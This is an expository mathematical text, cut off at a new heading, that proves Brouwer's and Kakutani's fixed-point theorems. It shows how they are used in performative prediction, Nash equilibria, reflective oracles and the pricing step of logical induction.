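# Brouwer's and Kakutani's fixed-point theorems in logical induction and reflective oracles

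## Why reasoning about oneself leads to fixed points

A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. The function f(x) = x² has the fixed points 0 and 1, while f(x) = x + 1 has none. A fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which a function must have a fixed point. Two such theorems from topology are Brouwer's, for continuous functions, and Kakutani's, for maps that assign a set of outputs to each input. Economists have long used both to show that markets and games have equilibria. Both theorems are also used to prove that two constructions in the theory of idealized reasoners exist. A logical inductor is a sequence of probability assignments to mathematical statements that no efficiently computable betting scheme can exploit. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Both constructions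 must describe a world that includes them, and their descriptions affect that world.

### Predictions that change their target

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast causes economic activity that makes the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) puts the reply in its simplest form. A forecaster announces a number ŷ between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows. The announcement is correct exactly when ŷ = R(ŷ), which means that ŷ is a fixed point of R.

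Traffic forecasts show how this works, since a forecast of an empty road attracts drivers. Suppose traffic is measured from 0 (an empty road) to 1 (a full one). A forecast of 0 leads to traffic of 0.8, a forecast of 1 deters enough drivers to reduce traffic to 0.2, and the response is linear in between, so a forecast of ŷ produces traffic of R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.3 is wrong because it produces traffic of 0.62, while a forecast of 0.5 produces traffic of 0.5 and is therefore correct.

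Any continuous R from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, even if R is not linear. This is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. It holds because R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least 0 when ŷ = 0 and at most 0 when ŷ = 1, so by continuity it must equal 0 somewhere in [0, 1]. Simon illustrated this with a square, in which any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to announce the right number, the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and may never be able to know it. The argument assumes that R is continuous, which is an idealization because drivers and voters come in whole numbers. The true response moves in small steps, so the fixed point of a smooth approximation is only approximately right.

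A forecaster who does not know the outcome can still require its prediction to be consistent with its own beliefs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a prediction as a fixed point if it matches the expert's beliefs after the expert has made it. This definition is closer to what a self-describing reasoner needs.

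### The smallest case

Now suppose the prediction and the outcome must each be yes or no, written 1 or 0. The outcome can depend on the prediction in four ways. If the outcome is always 0 or always 1, exactly one prediction is correct. If it matches the prediction, as in a bank run that happens if and only if people expect it, either prediction would be correct, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other. If it is the opposite of the prediction, no prediction is correct, because the map that sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 has no fixed point.

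Such a contrarian is easy to build. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a device that acts counter to any revealed prediction of its behaviour. She asks what happens if Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle, has to reveal its prediction to the device. No prediction it reveals can be correct, even if the world is deterministic and the intelligence has unlimited computing power.

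The prediction can be correct if it is a probability. Let q be the announced probability that the device outputs 1, and suppose the device responds by outputting 1 with probability 1 − q. The map q ↦ 1 − q on the interval [0, 1] has a fixed point at q = 1/2, so if the announced probability is 1/2, the device outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and the announcement is true. The constructions of logical inductors and reflective oracles both make this move from two truth values to a continuum of values between them.

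Letting the prediction be a probability is not quite enough to guarantee that a correct one exists. For example, a device might be given q, the predicted probability that it will output 1, and output 1 if q is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its response jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2, so no q is correct. There are two ways to repair this, and both appear later in more elaborate form. One is to allow only continuous responses. The other is to fill in the jump by letting the device output 1 with any probability when q is exactly 1/2. The response is then a set-valued map F, with F(q) = {1} below 1/2, F(q) = {0} above it, and F(1/2) = [0, 1]. A fixed point of such a map is an x that belongs to F(x), so 1/2 is a fixed point.

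Forecasters who cannot change the device can randomize their announcements. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The device outputs 1 after the lower number and 0 after the higher one, so the average outcome and the average announcement are both 1/2. A finer test weights each error by some function c of the announcement. The weighted errors then average 0.255 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)), which is tiny unless c changes sharply between the two numbers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that an efficient procedure can find randomized predictions that pass a chosen collection of such tests, however abruptly outcomes respond to the predictions. The 1954 proofs established existence but gave no method. However, every announcement in the example misses by 0.51, and Perdomo shows that predictions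 can be calibrated in this sense while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

The first setting where this matters is uncertainty about mathematics, which requires a few definitions. A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can follow; it may halt with an output or run forever. A sentence is a statement in a formal language with no blanks left to fill, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A theory is a set of axioms and everything provable from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs, "this program outputs 0 on input 7" is also a sentence of arithmetic. A probability assignment gives every sentence a number in [0, 1].

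Ordinary probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything. The rule works well for an unseen coin toss, where thinking harder does not help, but it does not allow for someone who has yet to work out the digit, or who has only an opinion about whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. That question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

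A machine also cannot simply be built to obey the rule. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute a probability function on the sentences of arithmetic that satisfies a natural set of axioms. The paper attributes this to the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a general statement to the probabilities of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues drop a condition of this kind and require logical consistency only in the limit. Their reasoner revises its probabilities each day. A sentence's probability on a given day is also the price at which traders may buy or sell a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

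A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so arithmetic can describe them, and some sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy this sentence below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents trades at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore admit only trading strategies that depend continuously on the prices. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

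### Agents that model other agents as programs

The other setting is game theory with programs as players. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other perfectly, each would play its best response to the other's choice. But in each of the four possible pairs of choices, the loser would win by switching, so the map from choices to best responses has no fixed point.

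If each program tries to get the answer by running the other's code, that code runs the first program's code in turn, and neither ever finishes. Classical game theory avoids this loop by letting players choose probabilities. When both play heads with probability 1/2, neither has a reason to change. But classical game theory treats players as special objects outside the computable world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary programs, no different in kind from the rest of the environment.

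Their tool is an oracle, an imaginary black box that a program may consult while running. The textbook example is a halting oracle, which tells whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It does not help here because it makes only ordinary programs predictable, and the opponent now has an oracle as well. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and tells whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below p, even if the program calls the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random. These random answers fill the jump at the threshold, as with the rude device, so a program that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

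Later work extends the idea to agents that learn. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a reflective oracle selects one commonly known fixed point for players who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Here too, the predictor's existence must be proved.

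### Three families of fixed points

In 2018, Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, sorted fixed-point theorems into topological, diagonal and iterative ones. The division is useful because the three kinds differ in what they provide besides the fixed point.

A topological fixed-point theorem proves that a fixed point exists from continuity and the shape of the space. In the elementary example of the pencil in the square, the proof shows that the pencil must cross the diagonal, but it doesn't show where, and it gives no reason to prefer one crossing if there are several.

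An iterative theorem gives conditions under which applying a function repeatedly leads to a fixed point. If each day's traffic forecast is the previous day's traffic, then starting from 0 the forecasts are 0, 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435, .... Each forecast is three fifths as far from 0.5 as the one before, so the sequence converges to 0.5, the only fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem for machine-learning models whose operators retrain them on data that the previous version has influenced. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. When the response is too strong, iteration can fail to converge. For example, the map q ↦ 1 − q sends 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.8 back to 0.2, so the values never get closer to the fixed point 1/2.

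Diagonal fixed points come from giving something its own code as input. Let g be a program that takes a program text x and prints the instruction "run x on input x", with the text of x written out in both places. Running g on its own text prints "run g on input g", which is the instruction just carried out. This instruction is therefore a program that prints itself, a fixed point of the operation that maps a program's text to its output. The construction produces the fixed point directly, without a search or any use of continuity.

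The same trick yields impossibility proofs when the function has no fixed point. If g instead runs x on input x and outputs the opposite, 1 minus the result, then g run on itself would have to output the opposite of its own output. It actually calls itself forever and outputs nothing. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, presents Cantor's theorem, the undecidability of halting and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as instances of one diagonal result.

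Logical inductors and reflective oracles use both diagonalization and topological fixed-point theorems. Diagonalization lets two programs contain each other's source code, or a sentence mention its own price. This self-reference can be contradictory if the only values available are 0 and 1. If values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the topological theorems can show that some consistent assignment exists.

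## What the two theorems say and why they hold

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems both place conditions on a map and on the set it acts on, based on continuity, compactness and convexity.

### Continuity, compactness and convexity

A sequence of points converges to a point z, its limit, if the distance to z eventually stays below any given positive number. A function f is continuous if it preserves limits: whenever the points xₖ converge to z, the values f(xₖ) converge to f(z). For a function on an interval, this means roughly that its graph can be drawn without lifting the pen. A continuous map of the plane can stretch, fold or crumple it like a sheet of rubber, but cannot tear it.

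A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. A subsequence is an infinite selection of the terms, kept in order. For example, the sequence 0.1, 0.9, 0.01, 0.99, 0.001, 0.999, ... does not converge, but its odd-numbered terms converge to 0. The interval [0, 1] is compact. Given any sequence in it, we can cut the interval in half, and at least one half contains infinitely many terms. We then cut that half in two, keep a part with infinitely many terms, and continue. The parts shrink to a single point, and picking a term from each part, always later in the sequence than the previous pick, gives a subsequence that converges to that point.

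A sequence can escape from a set in two ways. On the real line, the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... grows without bound. In the interval [0, 1), the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... converges to 1, which is not in the interval. In finitely many dimensions these are the only two ways, so a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and closed (it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences).

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Discs, triangles and cubes are convex, but a ring is not, because the segment between two opposite points crosses the hole. A convex set also contains every weighted average of finitely many of its points, provided the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

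Let [0, 1]ⁿ be the n-dimensional cube, the set of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1. Brouwer's theorem, which L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910, is that every continuous function from [0, 1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point.

### The proof on an interval

For n = 1, the argument given for traffic forecasts proves the theorem. The function f(x) − x is continuous, at least 0 at one end of the interval and at most 0 at the other, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 somewhere in the interval.

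The one-dimensional case can be proved without assuming the intermediate value theorem, using steps that also work in higher dimensions. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. If f(1) = 1, then 1 is a fixed point. Otherwise, divide [0, 1] into t equal parts and mark each division point x "up" if f(x) ≥ x and "down" if f(x) < x. The point 0 is up and the point 1 is down, so some up point a has a down point b as its right-hand neighbour. Do this for t = 1, 2, 3, .... By compactness, some subsequence of the points a converges to a point z. The matching points b also converge to z, because each is 1/t from its a. By continuity, f(a) ≥ a gives f(z) ≥ z, and f(b) < b gives f(z) ≤ z, since a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. Hence f(z) = z.

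The picture of a curve crossing a diagonal is not enough for a proof in two dimensions, as Nachbar (2022) explains in *Fixed Point Theorems*. The graph of a map from a square to itself is a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional cube, and the points where output equals input form a two-dimensional plane in that cube. A plane does not cut a four-dimensional cube in two, just as a line does not cut an ordinary cube in two, so a proof has to rule out that the surface winds around the plane without meeting it. The method of marking points still works, with three marks instead of two.

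### Sperner's lemma and the proof in the plane

The proof is easiest on a triangle, and the result for the square follows from it. Draw a triangle large enough to contain the square, and for each point x of the triangle let r(x) be the point of the square nearest to x. This point is unique because the midpoint of two equally near points would be nearer still, and by convexity it would lie in the square. The map r is continuous and leaves every point of the square where it is. If f is a continuous map from the square to itself, then x ↦ f(r(x)) is a continuous map from the triangle to itself. If z is a fixed point of this map, then z = f(r(z)) lies in the square, so r(z) = z and f(z) = z. The same argument works for any compact convex set, and *Lecture 16* (Wilkins, 2018) uses a map like r in the same way for Kakutani's theorem.

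The rest of the proof is combinatorial. Cut a triangle into smaller triangles that meet only at corners or along whole edges. Give every vertex one of three colours, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The three corners of the large triangle must have different colours, and a vertex on one of its sides must have the colour of one of that side's two endpoints. Interior vertices may have any colour. Sperner's lemma, from Emanuel Sperner's 1928 doctoral dissertation, is that the number of small triangles with all three colours is odd, so there is at least one.

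The proof in Shapiro's *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2015) counts the same edges in two ways. An edge of a small triangle is called a door if its ends have colours 1 and 2. Let S be the sum of the number of doors in each small triangle.

- A door in the interior belongs to two small triangles and adds 2 to S. A door on the boundary adds 1. Boundary doors occur only on the side between corners 1 and 2, because each of the other sides lacks one of the two colours. Along that side the colours start at 1 and end at 2, so they switch an odd number of times. Therefore S is odd.
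- A small triangle with all three colours has exactly one door. One with colours 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two doors, and any other has none. Therefore S equals the number of three-coloured triangles plus an even number.

It follows that the number of three-coloured triangles is odd.

To apply the lemma, we describe each point x of the triangle by three non-negative numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃) that sum to 1. These coordinates measure how much of each corner goes into the point. For example, corner 1 is (1, 0, 0), the midpoint between corners 1 and 2 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Let f be a continuous map from the triangle to itself. If f fixes one of the vertices, we have found a fixed point. Otherwise, f moves every vertex. A vertex's coordinates sum to 1 before and after the move, so at least one of them must decrease. We colour each vertex with the number (1, 2 or 3) of a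 coordinate that decreases.

This colouring satisfies Sperner's rules. At corner 1 only the first coordinate can fall, because the other two are 0, so the corner has colour 1. On the side between corners 1 and 2 the third coordinate is 0 and cannot fall, so every vertex there has colour 1 or 2. The other corners and sides work the same way.

For example, the map f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₃, x₁, x₂) rotates an equilateral triangle by a third of a full turn. Joining the midpoints of the sides cuts the triangle into four. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0) moves to (0, 1/2, 1/2), so its first coordinate falls and it has colour 1. The midpoint (0, 1/2, 1/2) has colour 2, and (1/2, 0, 1/2) has colour 3. The small triangle at corner 1 has colours 1, 1 and 3, the one at corner 2 has 2, 1 and 2, the one at corner 3 has 3, 2 and 3, and the middle one has all three colours. These four triangles have 0, 2, 0 and 1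 doors respectively, so S = 3. The middle triangle contains the centre, which is the map's only fixed point.

If a three-coloured triangle is small, f hardly moves its vertices, though the triangle may not contain a fixed point. To make this precise, Shapiro measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences in the three coordinates. Suppose that any two points of the small triangle are less than ε/8 apart, and that their images under f are too. Since f lowers the first coordinate of the vertex with colour 1, it can raise the first coordinate of any other vertex by at most ε/4. The same goes for the other two coordinates and their colours. At each vertex, at most two of the three coordinates can rise, and the falls must balance the rises, so f moves each vertex by at most ε.

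A point that f hardly moves may still be far from any fixed point. The map x ↦ x + 0.001(1 − x) on [0, 1] moves 0 by only 0.001, yet its only fixed point is 1. To get an exact fixed point, we take a limit. For each t = 1, 2, 3, ..., we cut each side of the large triangle into t equal parts, subdivide the triangle accordingly, and take a small triangle whose vertices p, q and r have colours 1, 2 and 3. By compactness, some subsequence of the points p converges to a point z, and since the small triangles shrink, the corresponding points q and r also converge to z. The first coordinate of f(p) is less than that of p for every t, so by continuity f₁(z) ≤ z₁. Similarly, the points q and r give f₂(z) ≤ z₂ and f₃(z) ≤ z₃. The coordinates of z and of f(z) each sum to 1, so none of the three inequalities can be strict, and f(z) = z.

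In n dimensions the triangle becomes a simplex with n + 1 corners (a tetrahedron when n = 3), and the proof needs n + 1 colours. A face of a small simplex is now a door if its n vertices have the colours 1 to n. Sperner's lemma in n − 1 dimensions shows that the number of doors on the boundary is odd, and the rest of the count is unchanged.

Shapiro also describes a way to search for a three-coloured triangle instead of only counting. The small triangles are treated as rooms, and the search is a walk that enters one through a door on the boundary and continues through unused doors. If the walk leads back outside, it can re-enter through another unused outer door, because the number of outer doors is odd. It can end only in a room with no second door, which has all three colours, though it may pass through very many rooms first.

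Although the number of three-coloured triangles is odd, the number of fixed points can be even or infinite. Nachbar's example, f(x) = −6x³ + 9x² − 3x + 4/9 on [0, 1], has exactly two fixed points, because its graph crosses the diagonal at 1/6 and touches it without crossing at 2/3. For f(x) = x, every point is fixed. Such functions are exceptional in a sense that can be made precise, but Brouwer's theorem allows them.

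### What goes wrong without each condition

Every condition matters, as these maps without fixed points show.

| Condition that fails | Set | Map |
|---|---|---|
| The set is bounded | the whole number line | x ↦ x + 1 |
| The set is closed | [0, 1), which excludes 1 | x ↦ (x + 1)/2 |
| The set is convex | a ring between two concentric circles, edges included | a half turn about the centre |
| The map is continuous | [0, 1] | 1 if x < 1/2, otherwise 0 |
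| The map stays in the set | [0, 1] | x ↦ x + 2 |

On [0, 1), the map x ↦ (x + 1)/2 halves the distance to 1 at each step, so its only possible fixed point is 1, which is not in the set. The half turn of the ring likewise has no fixed point, because it could fix only the centre, which is in the hole. The nearest-point argument does not work for the ring either, because all points of the inner circle are equally near to the centre, so r cannot be continuous there.

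Brouwer's theorem also holds for some sets that are not convex. A crescent is not convex, but a continuous map h with a continuous inverse deforms a disc into it. If g is a continuous map from the crescent to itself, then applying h, then g, then the inverse of h gives a continuous map from the disc to itself. This map has a fixed point x, so h(x) is a fixed point of g. The argument does not cover a ring, because no such deformation turns a disc into one. The spaces of probabilities in the later proofs are all convex, so those proofs need only the theorem for convex sets.

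The jump in the table is the response of the contrarian device from the previous section. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to it, and Kakutani's applies only after the gap is filled.

### Kakutani's theorem

A correspondence F on a set X assigns to each point x of X a set F(x) of points of X. Its graph is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in F(x). The graph is closed if y is in F(x) whenever xₖ converges to x, yₖ converges to y, and yₖ is in F(xₖ) for every k.

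Shizuo Kakutani proved the following theorem in 1941. Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space, and let F be a correspondence on X with a closed graph and non-empty, convex, closed values. Then some x in X belongs to F(x). The condition that the values are closed is redundant, because it follows from the definition of a closed graph with xₖ = x for every k. Many textbooks instead require upper hemicontinuity and closed values, which on a compact set is equivalent to having a closed graph.

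Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which every set F(x) contains a single point. If f is continuous, the correspondence F(x) = {f(x)} has a closed graph, and x belongs to F(x) exactly when f(x) = x.

The filled jump from the previous section, which drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 and has F(1/2) = [0, 1], satisfies all these conditions. If F(1/2) were only {0}, the graph would not be closed, because the pairs (0.49, 1), (0.499, 1), ... converge to (1/2, 1), which is not in the graph. Adding that pair closes the graph and makes F(1/2) = {0, 1}, but there is still no fixed point, since 1/2 is neither 0 nor 1. The only condition this correspondence fails is convexity, because {0, 1} is not convex.

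The proof replaces F by continuous functions that come ever closer to it. Begin with a triangle; other sets reduce to a simplex by the nearest-point map, as before. Cut the triangle into small triangles and choose, for each vertex v, any point v′ in F(v). Define a function f by f(v) = v′ at the vertices. Inside a small triangle with vertices u, v and w, define f by averaging, so that the point au + bv + cw, with weights a, b and c, goes to au′ + bv′ + cw′. Neighbouring triangles agree along their common edge, so f is continuous, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x. This point satisfies two equations:

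x = au + bv + cw

x = au′ + bv′ + cw′

Repeating this with finer and finer subdivisions gives a sequence of fixed points x. By compactness, on some subsequence these converge to a point z, and the weights and the chosen points u′, v′ and w′ converge too. The vertices u, v and w also converge to z because the triangles shrink. Since u′ is in F(u), v′ is in F(v), w′ is in F(w), and F has a closed graph, the limits of u′, v′ and w′ all belong to F(z). By the second equation, z is a weighted average of these limits, so z belongs to F(z) because F(z) is convex.

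The filled jump shows how the argument uses convexity. When [0, 1] is cut into thirds, the vertices 0 and 1/3 go to 1, the vertices 2/3 and 1 go to 0, and averaging between 1/3 and 2/3 gives f(x) = 2 − 3x. The fixed point is 1/2, the average of the vertices 1/3 and 2/3 and also of their values 1 and 0. Any division into an odd number of equal parts gives the same fixed point. In the limit, both 1 and 0 belong to F(1/2), and because F(1/2) is convex, their average 1/2 belongs to it too, so 1/2 is a fixed point of F. If F(1/2) were only {0, 1}, every approximating function would still have the fixed point 1/2, but 1/2 would not be a fixed point of F.

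There are other ways to construct the approximating functions. *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, a problem page for users of the proof-checking language Lean, outlines one that covers X with small balls and averages points chosen from the values of F. Nachbar instead surrounds the graph of F with a thin tube and picks a continuous function whose graph lies inside it. This version has a gap, because the theorem that supplies the function requires the slices of the tube to be convex, but they may not be. Replacing each slice with the smallest convex set containing it repairs the argument.

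### Infinitely many coordinates

Sentences of arithmetic and programs are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them 1, 2, 3, and so on. A probability assignment for all sentences, or an oracle for all programs, is then an infinite sequence x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) of numbers in [0, 1]. The set of all such sequences is a countable product of intervals, written [0, 1]^ℕ.

This set is convex, since averaging two sequences coordinate by coordinate gives numbers still between 0 and 1. Whether it is compact depends on how we define distance between sequences. Let eₖ be the sequence with 1 in place k and 0 everywhere else. If distance were the largest difference in any coordinate, then e₁, e₂, e₃, ... would all be at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence could converge. The set would then not be compact, even though it is closed and bounded.

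The product topology, which is the usual notion of closeness here, gives later coordinates less weight. One way to define it is by the distance

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁|/2 + |x₂ − y₂|/4 + |x₃ − y₃|/8 + ...

With this distance, a sequence of points converges exactly when each coordinate converges. Coordinate i contributes |xᵢ − yᵢ|/2ⁱ to the sum, so if the sum tends to 0, each coordinate's difference does too. Conversely, suppose every coordinate converges and we want the distance to the limit to be below 0.01. The coordinates after the eighth together contribute at most 1/256, which is less than 0.004, and the first eight together contribute less than 0.006 once enough terms have passed. The coordinates need not converge equally fast. For example, the points eₖ converge to the zero sequence because each coordinate is 0 from some term on.

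Compactness now follows from compactness of [0, 1]. Given a sequence of points, we can choose a subsequence along which the first coordinate converges, then a further subsequence of that one along which the second coordinate also converges, and so on. We then form a new sequence from the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on. From its i-th term on, this new sequence is a subsequence of the i-th one, so its i-th coordinate converges for every i. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, but it involves no self-reference and is unrelated to diagonal fixed points.

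The topology that makes the space compact also makes fewer functions continuous. Any continuous function of the first thousand coordinates is still continuous, and so is the infinite sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + ⋯. The least upper bound of all the coordinates is not continuous, since it equals 1 at every eₖ but 0 at their limit.

In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg independently extended Kakutani's theorem to locally convex Hausdorff spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Such a space is a vector space with a notion of closeness for which addition and scaling are continuous, distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one. The space of all infinite sequences of real numbers is an example, because its basic neighbourhoods restrict finitely many coordinates to open intervals and leave the others free. In a locally convex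 Hausdorff space, a correspondence on a non-empty, compact, convex set has a fixed point if its graph is closed and its values are non-empty and convex.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proves this by reducing it to finitely many dimensions. Because the set is compact, we can choose finitely many points so that every point of the set is close to one of them. Applying Kakutani's theorem to the set of weighted averages of the chosen points gives a point x close to some member of F(x), and a limit argument finishes the proof. Cobzaş (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces*, proves the theorem by a different method that goes back to Juliusz Schauder.

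The case of [0, 1]^ℕ reduces to Kakutani's theorem on finite cubes. Let F be a correspondence that satisfies the conditions, and fix a number n. For a point u of the finite cube [0, 1]ⁿ, add infinitely many zeros to get a point of [0, 1]^ℕ, apply F, and keep only the first n coordinates of each point in the result. This gives a correspondence on [0, 1]ⁿ. Its values are non-empty and convex, because cutting off coordinates preserves averages, and its graph is closed because [0, 1]^ℕ is compact. By Kakutani's theorem, it has a fixed point u. Let xₙ be u followed by zeros. Then F(xₙ) contains a point yₙ that agrees with xₙ in the first n coordinates, so the distance between xₙ and yₙ is at most 1/2ⁿ. Some subsequence of the points xₙ converges to a point z, and the matching points yₙ also converge to z. Since the graph of F is closed, z belongs to F(z).

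### Nash's proof that games have equilibria

The best-known use of Kakutani's theorem is in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which proves in barely a page that every game with n players, each with a finite number of options, has an equilibrium. A player's options are called pure strategies, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each. A profile consists of one mixed strategy for each player, and it is an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

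Nash says that a profile Q counters a profile P if each player's strategy in Q earns that player the highest possible expected payoff against the other players' strategies in P. Let F(P) be the set of all profiles that counter P. A profile that counters itself is an equilibrium, so it is enough to find a P that belongs to F(P). The profiles form a compact convex set, because each player's probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. The remaining conditions are also easy to check:

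- F(P) is non-empty, because a continuous payoff has a maximum on a compact set.
- F(P) is convex. A player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.
- The graph is closed. If Qₖ counters Pₖ for every k, no alternative strategy does better than the one in Qₖ, and since payoffs are continuous, this remains true in the limit.

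Kakutani's theorem then provides the equilibrium. Nash credits David Gale with the suggestion to use it.

In Matching Pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second player choose heads. The first player wants to match, so the best response is p = 1 if q > 1/2 and p = 0 if q < 1/2. At q = 1/2 both options have the same expected payoff, so every p from 0 to 1 is a best response. The second player's best responses jump in the opposite direction at p = 1/2. Each player is indifferent at the jump, so the best responses there include every probability from 0 to 1, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The only fixed point is p = q = 1/2.

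Later existence proofs follow this plan. Each starts with a compact convex set of candidates, defines F(x) as the set of candidates that are correct responses to x, and checks that F has non-empty convex values and a closed graph. Most of the ingenuity goes into choosing F so that its fixed points are the desired objects and every tie allows all intermediate values.

A year later, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. Nash calls this proof a considerable improvement. Each player shifts probability gradually towards better options instead of jumping to a best response. An option's gain is how much switching to it would raise the player's payoff, or 0 if switching would not raise it. The map adds each option's gain to its probability, then divides by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains so that the probabilities again sum to 1. In Matching Pennies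 with stakes of 1, suppose both players always choose heads. The second player loses 1 but would win 1 with tails, so tails has a gain of 2 and its probability becomes (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, at least one option that each player uses has a payoff no higher than the player's average, so its gain is 0. The map divides that option's probability by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains, which would lower the probability if any gain were positive. But the probability stays the same at a fixed point, so all the gains are 0. No player can do better by switching, and the profile is therefore an equilibrium.

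## How Brouwer's theorem sets the prices in logical induction

Nash's second proof uses a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards better options and leaves them unchanged at an equilibrium. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar map for prices, which raises the price of whatever traders want to buy and lowers the price of whatever they want to sell. Because this map is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of prices that it leaves unchanged.

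### The logical induction criterion

A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day, starting on day 1. The price of a sentence φ is also its probability, and a share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true. A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a program that lists finitely many proved sentences each day and never takes one back. On day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

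A trading strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices through day n and gives the number of shares to buy for each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. The formula may use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the operation 1/max(1, x), which allows division without dividing by 0. All of these are continuous, so every trading strategy is continuous. Trades take place at the current price, so buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A trader is efficient if some program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

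Most of the sentences that traders buy and sell are still unsettled, so the definition must specify how to value shares in them. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on the deductive process's list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. For example, it must make "φ and ψ" true exactly when it makes both φ and ψ true. A plausible world may still be impossible. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 3 and 7 stays plausible until the process lists theorems that rule it out. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there, with shares it has sold counted as debts.

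A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarizes this as a ban on unbounded profit from bounded risk.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader loses 50 cents a day in the worst plausible world. If it appears on day t, that loss stays below t/2 dollars, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day in every plausible world. The trader therefore exploits the market. If the theory could neither prove nor refute the sentence, the same purchases would not exploit the market, because the possible loss would grow as fast as the possible gain.

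A trader can also profit from sentences that the theory never proves or disproves. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the process has listed "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, so the criterion forces the prices of related sentences to become consistent even when the theory can't prove or disprove them.

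### Prices at which a strategy gains nothing

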